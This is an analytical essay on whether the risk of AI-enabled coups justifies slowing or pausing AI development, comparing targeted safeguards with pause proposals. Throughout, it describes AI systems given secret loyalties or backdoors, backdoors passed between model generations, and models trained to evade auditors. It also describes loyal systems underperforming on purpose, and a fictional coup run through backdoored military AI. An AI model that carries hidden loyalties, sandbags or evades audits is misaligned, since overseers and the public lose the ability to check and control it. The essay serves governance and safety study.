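# Does the risk of AI-enabled coups justify slowing or pausing AI development?

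## How advanced AI could help a small group seize power

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power, by one person or a small group, that advanced AI makes possible. People give the orders, and AI supplies the labour, weapons or plans. In an AI takeover, by contrast, AI systems seize power for themselves against the wishes of every human. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), think the most likely perpetrators are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects (the companies or state programmes that build the most capable systems). They think established democracies could be targets too.

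People who take this danger seriously disagree about whether it justifies slowing or pausing AI development. Some want development to continue with specific safeguards, while others want it slowed or halted. Still others think that slowing would itself concentrate power or hand it to authoritarian states. The question is hard partly because almost any restraint on AI puts someone in charge of enforcing it. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, worries that concentration of power could be the "default path", but he rejects the idea that only the government and a few laboratories should have advanced AI. Someone who shares his worry could easily conclude that access should be limited in that way.

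### Why coups have needed many people

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers order troops to seize key buildings and declare the old government finished. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state undermines the courts, the legislature and other checks until nothing constrains their power. His example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but had gradually become an authoritarian state by 2020.

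Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, argues that the outcome of a military coup depends more on what soldiers expect than on force. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each wants to join the side he expects to win. Before the coup, an officer who hates the government obeys it anyway, because he expects his colleagues to arrest him if he doesn't. The plotters have to change that expectation. They might capture the radio station and announce that the senior generals back them, or gather the top commanders, tell them that everyone present has already agreed, and count on nobody objecting. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government, because the soldiers who prefer it cannot safely find out how many others do too.

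A group that seizes power can still lose it. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule. An executive coup also needs officials who will carry out orders, and supporters who must be given some plausible justification. Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that rulers have needed a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, as well as the labour and cooperation of ordinary people. AI could remove both needs.

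A small group would need very capable AI to seize power this way. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson argues that the risk changes when AI and robots can fully replace soldiers and officials. If AI only makes those people more productive, the leader still depends on humans who can refuse. The Forethought paper therefore covers only AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can also control robots in place of soldiers and manual workers. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough for just 10% of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to a plotter, provided the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

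### Three risk factors

Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce openly obeys one leader or a small group over the law and institutions. This requires no conspiracy, because a president can argue openly that the commander-in-chief ought to command the robots. Davidson thinks such a robot army would go against the intent of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids it. Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups predicts resistance, and pressure to make military systems follow the law. It argues that these probably will not be enough, partly because a war or an emergency could rush deployment, and partly because "follow the law" is hard to specify when, for example, a court and a president each declare the other's orders illegal.

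An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users but covertly serves someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover, and putting it into a prominent product would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Automated AI research would change this. If AI systems did the development work and obeyed the chief executive, they could insert the loyalty themselves, and each generation could pass it to the next, eventually including systems that run military hardware. Detection will improve too, and hiding a loyalty may not be inherently easier than finding one. The concern is that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its models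 and training data.

Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. A gap could open between projects because training costs keep rising, because a government merges projects, or because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates rapidly. Such an explosion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. A second gap could open inside the leading project. As models grow more dangerous, the company restricts who may use them, and as AI replaces researchers, fewer people need access. Executives or senior officials could end up as the only humans with the unrestricted version. Stead and Hobbs add that access can become unequal suddenly if someone hacks the systems or takes control of them by force or by policy.

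*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists several developments that could make it harder for a small group to seize power: the intelligence explosion may never happen or may fizzle, more companies may become able to develop frontier models, and commercial competition may keep strong models available to consumers.

Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" uses a fictional case to show how the factors reinforce one another. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives Dr Nathan Reeves very broad authority over it. Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him (singular loyalty). He comes to fear that the Pentagon will weaponise the technology, and he consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use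 (exclusive access). The adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to Reeves (secret loyalty). His AI workforce builds the backdoor, each generation copies it into the next, and outside testers miss it because Prometheus is far ahead of every competitor. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that run on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

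Each factor makes the next one easier to acquire. Obedient systems do the tampering that human engineers might have refused or reported, and superior AI hides the result. The factors can also reinforce each other in the other direction, since secretly loyal systems could underperform for everybody except their master and give his opponents bad advice. But the story is an illustration, and it requires the government to centralise development, let one man dismiss the staff, and arm itself from a single source. Each step can be plausible even if the whole chain is unlikely. The story's most realistic feature may be that Reeves drifts into a position where he can seize power without having set out to do so.

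### Routes to a coup

Military AI could give a small group new ways to seize power. If the armed forces had already deployed autonomous weapons widely, a head of state could order a coup using systems built to obey him, a developer could activate a secret loyalty in them, or someone with far superior cyber capabilities could hack many of them at once. Hacking would be easier if one project's AI had designed most of the systems and they shared the same flaws. Even without such deployment, a company with a near-monopoly on advanced AI and its own robot factories could secretly manufacture an army of small drones before anyone stopped it. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He told AXRP he thinks this is because soldiers loyal to the law operate the weapons and several competing firms supply them. Both safeguards would disappear if autonomous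 weapons replaced the soldiers and one AI project dominated the supply.

AI could also help with more familiar kinds of coup. Forethought reports that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though mature democracies rarely see even an attempt. Democracies have proved more vulnerable to backsliding, the gradual removal of checks on a leader, and Davidson cites Hungary and Venezuela as examples. Cheap AI labour would let a government watch more people and enforce laws selectively against opponents. It could also replace officials who might have refused an order or leaked it. Tax revenue from AI companies could give the government less reason to care whether its citizens prosper, as oil revenue does in some states. AI could help with military coups too. If most officers rely on the same AI adviser, a plotter who hacks it can have it tell all of them at once that the coup has already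 won, which is the role the radio station plays in Singh's account.

The two kinds of coup could become possible at different times. Davidson expects coups that use robot armies to need very advanced systems, but he thinks today's AI could already do a lot of surveillance and monitoring of online speech. A halt to training stronger models would leave today's AI available.

### How likely is it?

In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson guessed that the risk of a coup in the United States over the next 30 years is "10% or something", compared with "maybe around 2%" from existing political trends without AI. He gave no figure for the next five years but would not rule out a coup in that time, because AI research might be automated within three years and the rest could follow quickly.

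This estimate is a judgement, because the AI systems such a coup would depend on don't exist yet and mature democracies have had very few ordinary coups to extrapolate from. Davidson bases it on a forecast of fast AI progress, American reluctance to regulate AI companies and weak constraints on the president, so different policies should change it. The estimate is mainly useful for specifying the size of the claim, which is that AI makes a coup about five times as likely and adds about eight percentage points to its probability. Someone who thinks AI adds one point will accept far smaller sacrifices to prevent a coup.

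### Which preconditions exist in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI already hold models far more powerful than those they have released, and an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, because many doubt that the companies can release them safely. Insiders therefore already have more powerful AI than everyone else, and keeping models internal for safety could widen that gap. But a coup would need more exclusive access than this, since two rival companies have such models and many employees at each evidently know what the models can do.

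The share of AI research that these models carry out is harder to judge from outside. Mills reports that they are rapidly improving at AI research, among other fields. According to Davidson, the secret-loyalty route would more or less require AI to do most AI research. Human researchers are clearly still involved, since they are arguing about whether to train new models at all and have described the argument to a journalist. An executive who wanted to tamper with a model in secret would still have to get past them.

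Armed forces use a great deal of AI but few fully autonomous weapons. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that American systems are mostly narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and that drones still need significant pilot involvement. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out. Fully autonomous weapons are hard to count because, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

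The robot armies that some routes to a coup require do not yet exist, but the trend is towards more autonomy. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in February that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes as the military's twelfth combatant command. Two months later, a memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Steckler expects peacetime bureaucracy and a weak industrial base to hold adoption back, but expects a total war with a peer adversary to reduce most of those barriers. Forethought fears that militaries will skimp on vetting in such a war.

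### What "slowing" could mean, and what would justify it

The word "slowing" covers at least four policies, which would leave power in different hands.

- Companies could agree on a pace among themselves. Mills mentions a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits, and an essay on pacing the frontier by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which a colleague quoted in September 2026. The companies would keep their models and police one another.
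- One government could impose a slowdown on the projects within its reach. Foreign projects would carry on, and the government would gain a say over the domestic ones.
- Several states could agree to an international pause, a halt above a set capability or computing threshold until stated conditions are met. The UN talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent. Any single country can block a decision there, and in November 2026 the delegates agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News reported.
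- States could ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts across most intellectual work, with no plan to resume. If the ban held, the most extreme routes to a coup would stay closed. Somebody would have to enforce it for as long as it lasted.

An argument that runs from coups to any of these policies has to pass three tests.

1. The risk is large. Davidson's eight added points would be large if he is right, but they are one researcher's guess. An advocate of slowing needs either better grounds for a figure like that or a reason why a smaller chance of a permanent dictatorship is enough.
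2. Slowing lowers the risk by more than safeguards alone would. The proper comparison is a world that adopts the rules, audits and shared access that Forethought recommends, rather than a world that does nothing. Davidson expects the danger to pass once society runs on AI systems that maintain a balance of power. If so, a temporary delay helps only to the extent that people use the time to get there safely.
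3. Slowing does not concentrate more power than it disperses. This depends on how people would enforce the policy: who keeps the strongest existing models, who controls the computing power, and who decides when development resumes. A pause that stopped every company and left one government office with exclusive access would fail.

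## The case for targeted safeguards instead of a pause

The main alternative to a slowdown is to keep developing AI while making it hard for anyone to use it for a coup. Forethought proposes three kinds of safeguard: rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce the rules, and arrangements that share power over AI among many people. The rules mainly address singular loyalty, the technical measures secret loyalty, and the power-sharing arrangements exclusive access, though the three overlap a good deal.

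### Rules, enforcement and shared power

The most basic safeguard is a rule that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. A developer would write this rule into its model spec, the document that sets out how its AI should behave, and train the AI to comply. Governments could put similar rules into contracts or legislation, which are harder to establish than company policies but harder to remove.

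For armies, Forethought also recommends preventing any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. One option is to keep the existing chain of command, so that each junior officer controls a few autonomous weapons and a general can command a large number only through human subordinates. Another is to require several senior people to approve any order to a large group of weapons, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Under either option, a plotter would again need other people's cooperation. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on citizens at home.

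Armed forces should also buy from several suppliers, so that one compromised supplier isn't enough to carry out a coup. The AI models that design the weapons have to come from several projects too, since one project could otherwise compromise every supplier's products at once.

Some of these rules are hard to write. Inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so the model spec has to forbid it separately. But safety researchers plant hidden loyalties on purpose to practise finding them, and an AI that refused every such request would obstruct their work. Forethought suggests allowing these requests but logging them and later checking them against the requester's official duties, or requiring several people to sign off. Rules for disputes about what the law means are even harder to write. Developers could train AI systems to defer to a committee, but if every AI system did so, the committee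 could use them to stage a coup.

The technical measures are meant to enforce the rules even against the people who run the company. Guardrails make the AI refuse harmful requests. Because some preparations for a coup look like ordinary lobbying, reviewers also search logs for patterns that no single conversation would reveal. Auditors search models for secret loyalties. To make these harder to insert, separate human teams control different stages of development, several people review all the code, and staff record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that anyone can check it for changes. Executives should not be able to get a version without guardrails on their own authority. Testers try to defeat all these safeguards under realistic conditions.

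To share power, AI projects would first tell employees, officials, independent experts and legislators from all the major parties both what their models can do, including models used only internally, and who is using large amounts of compute. Independent boards and government contracts would give more people a say over dangerous projects. Access to the AI itself would depend on the capability, because some capabilities are dangerous no matter who has them.

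| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Cyber offence and defence | At first only those securing critical systems, under close monitoring; more people later |
| AI research | Employees on several teams, and auditors |
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible; otherwise staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

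Companies can keep a dangerous model from the public without giving their executives exclusive access to it, by letting auditors and legislators use it too.

### Why not a single project?

Some people in the United States have called for merging frontier development into one national project. Forethought advises against this unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. The project's staff would know far more than anyone else about hiding and detecting secret loyalties, so outsiders couldn't audit it reliably, and its own AI auditors might share the loyalty they were looking for. It would face no commercial pressure from competitors to release its best models. The government and armed forces would also depend on one supplier for all their AI.

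A single centralised project could also have advantages, since it could end the domestic race, spend more on safety and protect its models better from foreign spies. If a government centralises, Forethought wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and several organisations to sell access to what it builds.

Davidson was a little more favourable to centralisation on AXRP. He thinks a national project designed carefully around this risk could be safer than the situation in 2025, when very little constrained either companies or the president. He still prefers several regulated projects, and thinks even two would provide much of the benefit. Each could audit the other's models, and one company's AI could control a military robot while the other's could shut it down.

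### What Forethought says about pace

Forethought does not propose a pause or a general slowdown. It calls the risk "alarmingly high" but believes countermeasures could reduce it to "very low levels" if work on them begins immediately. The safeguards have to be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

Some of the recommendations would slow particular activities. Regulators could require approval for certain dangerous developments, and if testers keep getting past the guardrails, companies should deploy their models more cautiously. Security checks also take up researchers' time. But these measures restrict specific uses and projects, and training could otherwise continue.

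Davidson discussed slowing more directly in Forethought's LessWrong post announcing the paper. He wrote that if the world won't slow AI development over the risk of AI takeover, arguing for a slowdown based on the risk of coups "might be more convincing" and achieve many of the same goals. He was commenting on persuasion, not claiming that the danger of coups requires a slowdown, and the post then directed readers to the safeguards.

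One commenter on the Forethought post supported its recommendations but thought they might not be enough, and suggested that coups could be a reason to pause that the public would grasp more easily than misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The case for safeguards is weakest on timing. The paper warns that capabilities could arrive quickly and that good rules may not be ready. Someone who expects legislators and auditors to be late could accept all of Forethought's recommendations and still want more time.

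### Could a leader simply remove the safeguards?

A president or chief executive powerful enough to stage a coup may also be powerful enough to abolish the rules against one. Forethought accepts that this risk is real but gives several replies. A leader can't unilaterally remove some measures, such as government oversight of a company or terms of service that the supplier enforces technically. Other measures become harder to remove if they impose little burden and people understand the reasons for them. Leaders may also never think seriously about seizing power unless an obvious opportunity comes up. Even powerful people have a reason to support protection for everyone, since none of them can be sure of being the one who ends up in power.

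The point about opportunity seems right for somebody like the fictional Dr Reeves, who drifted into a coup. The appeal to uncertainty is less persuasive once one project or politician is clearly ahead, because those in the lead have a good idea of who would win. This is a reason to establish the safeguards early.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested how much protection contract terms provide. The two signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. After months of negotiations failed, Defence Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

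Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that courts split over two designations of the company. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

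According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon saw as essential, not because the company supported more regulation. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks. Anthropic said after the ruling that it disagreed and was considering further review.

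Anthropic kept its terms, and the Pentagon could not make it drop them. In that narrow sense, the safeguard worked as Forethought hoped. But the Pentagon could stop using Claude and look for a supplier with fewer conditions. Defense News reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, a loss that other companies will have noticed.

The case also shows that two of the safeguards conflict. Buying from several suppliers protects a government against one company's secret loyalties, but it also makes a company that refuses an order easier to replace. Davidson had anticipated something like this on AXRP in 2025, when he said that a few competing companies might have little power to bargain with a president who wanted AI without guardrails. A law binding every supplier would solve the problem, if Congress were willing to pass it against the president's wishes.

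The government's side of the argument also deserves some weight. The majority worried that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of a military operation. An unelected private company that can decide which operations go ahead also has considerable power. According to Defense News, Anthropic's stated reasons were that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, so the dispute was not directly about coups.

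### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

Auditors with a lot of access have had some success finding hidden objectives. Forethought wants future work to build on an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. Teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while a team that could only talk to the model did not. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with deliberately hidden behaviours, produced more mixed results. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour, and auditing was harder when they had trained the model more thoroughly to conceal it.

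A real plotter would be much harder to catch. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that researchers had mostly studied sleeper agents as a model of accidental misalignment, where no human is trying to help the AI pass the tests. An executive who knew the auditors' methods could train the model to evade them. Davidson wants researchers to play attacker and defender with varying degrees of access, to learn when the defender reliably wins. He also suggests that companies deposit copies of their models in a secure place, so that a plotter could not destroy the evidence and auditors could examine the models again years later with better tools.

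Auditors can't yet promise to find a loyalty that a well-equipped insider has tried to hide in an AI model. That is a strong reason not to let these models control weapons or design them unsupervised, but a weaker reason to stop training new models, because a government can refuse to arm an AI system it doesn't trust.

### Coup risk against AI takeover risk

Safeguards against coups could do more harm than good if they made an AI takeover more likely. In the Forethought post, Davidson argued that work on coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only one tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people are doing it. Commenters replied that this ratio creates a problem.

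Suppose an AI takeover destroys all the value of the future and a human takeover destroys a tenth of it. A measure that cuts the risk of a coup by 5 percentage points then saves 0.5% of that value in expectation (0.05 × 0.1), but it loses the same amount if it also raises the risk of AI takeover by 0.5 points. Davidson told AXRP that he puts the risk of AI takeover at roughly 10%, about the same as his estimate for an AI-enabled coup in the United States. At this ratio, eliminating that coup risk would be worth only about as much as cutting the risk of AI takeover by one point.

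One commenter drew the stranger conclusion that anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10% should welcome a human takeover if it would end the race that makes AI takeover likely. The commenter reasoned that a human takeover would then mean losing a tenth of everything for certain instead of risking all of it.

Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup paper, thinks this gets the probabilities wrong. To seize power, a coup leader has to trust AI systems and can't easily use humans to keep them in check, because most humans oppose the plan. If the systems still hand power to the leader, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup. Successful coups would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. He concedes that anyone who accepts the one-tenth ratio has to be "pretty careful" about how each safeguard affects AI takeover.

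Davidson replies in the same discussion that most of the safeguards reduce the risks from both coups and misaligned AI. Audits can find a loyalty whether a human planted it or it arose by accident, and security against tampering also makes it harder for a misaligned AI to pass its goals to its successors. Preventing coups could also reduce the risk from misaligned AI less directly. If the winner of the AI race can seize a country, everyone has more reason to race. A misaligned AI could gain influence by offering power to ambitious humans, and a plotter might train AI to deceive auditors or might carry out AI-written plans that nobody fully understood.

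He is less sure about transparency, and he makes an exception for centralisation because he guesses that a single project would increase the risk of human takeover but reduce the risk from misaligned AI. So the ratio matters most for Forethought's advice against a single project. If merging the companies cut AI takeover risk by one percentage point, someone who accepted the one-tenth ratio should tolerate up to ten extra points of coup risk.

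Davidson himself doubts the ratio. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, he leans towards thinking that a human takeover of the world would be worse than an AI takeover. Developers train AI systems to be kind and honest and can monitor them closely, whereas evolution and ordinary life have often rewarded human selfishness. An AI that seized power would have failed to learn obedience, but it might still have learned decent values. A human who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless, and might also be sadistic or vengeful.

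This depends on future AI systems resembling the fairly pleasant ones he had in mind. He acknowledges that companies may increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward getting things done, which could produce systems that waste most of the future on goals nobody values. The comparison is also about control of the whole world. A coup in one country might be much less bad, particularly if other countries were strong enough to contain the new ruler.

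## The case for slowing or halting AI development

The argument for slowing down starts from a weakness in the case for safeguards, which is that laws, audits and procurement rules take years to establish. Fourteen months after Anthropic and the Pentagon signed their contract, courts were still ruling on a dispute over its terms. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that very fast AI progress would leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error, which is how institutions usually learn.

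The capabilities that make a coup possible may arrive before the safeguards against one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI will automate AI research range from 2028, little more than a year away, to 2033.

Forethought warns that once AI research is automated, a small lead could quickly become a large one. If one company is three months ahead of the next and automation makes its research ten times as fast, it will have made two and a half years of progress at the old pace by the time the second company automates too. If development were slower, the second company might still be close enough to audit the first one's models or compete with them.

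Racing also discourages companies from adopting known safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, talks to security experts at the major AI companies. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, these experts assume that the Chinese state has probably already penetrated their systems, and the measures that might keep it out would slow a company down relative to its competitors. Weak security matters for coups because an intruder who can steal a model may also be able to tamper with it. If all the companies slowed down together, each could improve its security without falling behind the others.

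If all this is right, slowing gives people more time to build safeguards and keeps rivals closer together while they do. How much time depends on who slows down. Scher's group estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before somebody else did. A commenter on the forum post *Is pausing AI possible* guessed that a strictly enforced compute threshold would slow progress by a factor of two to four, and doubted that even the best policies could delay superhuman AI by more than a couple of years. Two years is long enough to pass a law, but it may not be long enough to learn how to find a secret loyalty hidden by a skilled insider, and six months almost certainly isn't.

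### What pause campaigners worry about

Most people campaigning for a pause are worried about a danger other than coups. PauseAI, an international volunteer movement, wants a ban on creating superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Power grabs are a secondary argument for the movement. Its *FAQ* argues from the risk of human extinction and does not mention coups. Its 2026 campaign page, *AI is not just coming for your job*, begins with unemployment, moves on to loss of control, and refers once, in passing, to companies reshaping "the balance of power".

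Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have the same priorities. They acknowledge in their paper that surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression could produce extreme concentrations of power, but they think humanity would probably survive this. They want a halt mainly because they think misaligned superintelligence would plausibly cause extinction. But they add that even if alignment turned out to be easy, world leaders would probably want years to deal with problems such as power concentration.

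This difference in motive affects when a pause should end. PauseAI would let development resume once people know how to build provably safe AI. But an AI that reliably obeys its owner could pass many safety tests, and a coup plotter needs that kind of AI. The FAQ has a second condition, democratic control of powerful AI, but doesn't explain how to check it. Anyone who wants a pause because of coups would have to spell out that condition, and the result would probably resemble Forethought's list of safeguards.

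### Aguirre's gates

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, gives the concentration of power more attention. The institute opposes both "extreme power concentration" and loss of control. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines full AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. He argues that people are so effective because they have all three, so a machine with all three could replace them entirely. His "gates" are limits that would stop anyone from building such a machine.

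Aguirre calls AI inside the gates "Tool AI". A tool can be very capable but narrow, like the Go-playing program AlphaGo, or general but weak and dependent on people. Systems with two of the three properties are riskier, and he thinks managing them will take major effort. Developers could also combine several limited components into a larger system that people can monitor. He believes tools like these could deliver almost everything people want from AI, though he accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer.

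To keep the gates closed, Keep the Future Human proposes four measures:

- standard methods of tracking the compute that AI uses
- hard caps on that compute, enforced through law and through the chips themselves
- strict legal liability for developers of highly autonomous, general and capable AI
- safety and security requirements that increase with a system's capability and risk.

Aguirre gives example caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one.

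In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that AI smarter than humans would concentrate power in whichever company or government controlled it, or in the AI itself if nobody did. He therefore calls closing the gates the "first and most important step". He doubts that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would do much to spread power. Users can strip out the models' guardrails, and open alternatives have not stopped Microsoft, Apple and Google from dominating operating systems. He prefers publicly owned AI, payments to the people whose data trains the models, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

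The gates would block the coups that depend on AI replacing most soldiers and officials, but they would be less effective against narrower systems. A swarm of drones that can only fight is autonomous and capable but not general, so it could count as Tool AI. Aguirre himself warns that powerful tools would give many more people skilled and completely loyal help. His example is someone who wants chemical weapons and no longer has to persuade a team of chemists to make them. An official who wants to spy on opponents would benefit in the same way. Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safety methods may be enough to prevent this misuse if people manage the systems and access to them responsibly, but those people might include a plotter in government.

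His proposals for sharing wealth would not stop a coup on their own, although people with independent incomes might find it easier to resist one. The duty of loyalty would help more directly by making it illegal to sell an assistant that secretly worked for someone else.

### If nobody can control superintelligence

Aguirre's later essay, *Control Inversion*, challenges an assumption behind the most extreme coup scenarios, that a person could use superintelligence to take power and keep it. He says meaningful control requires that people can understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that they could do almost none of this with a superintelligence.

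One of his reasons is that controlling such a system would mean outwitting an opponent faster and more strategic than any human. Another applies even if the system is perfectly aligned. He compares its owner to a chief executive whose staff do nearly a year of work in each week the executive experiences, so most decisions are over before the executive hears of them. He also expects competition to push people into handing over more and more authority. He concludes that whoever built superintelligence first would not control it "for long if at all", and that the system would absorb power instead of granting it to them.

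If Aguirre is right, a coup that relied on superintelligence would turn into an AI takeover, and the plotter would lose power too. Such coups would then add little to the case for slowing, because anyone who accepted his argument would already want to stop superintelligence for fear of losing control of it. His view also conflicts with Finnveden's argument that successful coups would mostly happen in worlds where alignment had gone well, since Aguirre doesn't think alignment would be enough to keep the plotter in charge.

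But Aguirre's argument leaves a good deal of the coup risk in place. The AI that Forethought worries about only has to surpass top human experts, and people might be able to control such a system even if they could not control a superintelligence. Even a plotter who controlled the system for only a month could remove a government. And ambitious people who have never heard of the argument, or don't believe it, could still attempt a coup.

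### What the compute limits would stop

A compute cap prevents dangerous capabilities only if developing them takes more compute than the cap allows. According to Scher and colleagues, many models close to the frontier in 2025 took only a little more than 10²⁴ operations to train: about 4 × 10²⁴ for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand, so they would affect the same model very differently. One example is a hypothetical frontier model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times as many as gpt-oss-120B.

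| Proposal | Training limit (operations) | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Allowed, and the developer could train one 20 times larger |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Banned, at five times the limit |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Banned, at 50 times the limit |

PauseAI would also ban models that have more than a trillion parameters or that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The capability condition would cover every frontier model of 2026, regardless of the compute used to train it, but PauseAI admits that it is hard to predict a model's capabilities before training.

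The hypothetical model would fall well below Aguirre's cap. The cap might still prevent superintelligence, which is its main purpose, but it protects much less well against coups, because the models it allows are already good enough to help a government watch its citizens.

Any fixed cap also weakens over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The Scher paper uses an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ in about two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, eventually to the point of monitoring ordinary home computers, or restrict research into better algorithms. Scher's group proposes restricting research, which it regards as normally a bad idea but necessary here.

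### Who would enforce a pause?

Restrictions on chips and research give the authorities new powers. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways the transition to AGI could go badly, points out that a policy that reduces one danger can increase another. Some risks are a reason to restrict access to models and research, while the risk of concentrated power is a reason to widen it.

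The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows how much enforcement a serious halt might need. Training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Police and intelligence agencies would locate existing AI chips. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would also use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to check what researchers were working on. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

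These powers could become even more intrusive. The draft focuses on training, but it warns that if someone has already built an AI that can automate much of AI development, governments would also need to control how people run models. The unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI may already be close to that capability.

The group concedes that its agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk" but believes the current path is more dangerous. If a private company builds an aligned superintelligence with little public oversight, one to ten people might control it. A halt would prevent this and give governments time to create better institutions. The United States already inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports and conducts extensive surveillance. The group thinks that narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control could limit abuse.

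This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon and doubts that other safeguards will work, because a register of chips is far less useful to a dictator than a superintelligence. But the group compares its agreement with a future that has hardly any oversight. Someone who expects Forethought's safeguards to work should compare the agreement with a future that has them, and its advantage over that future is less clear.

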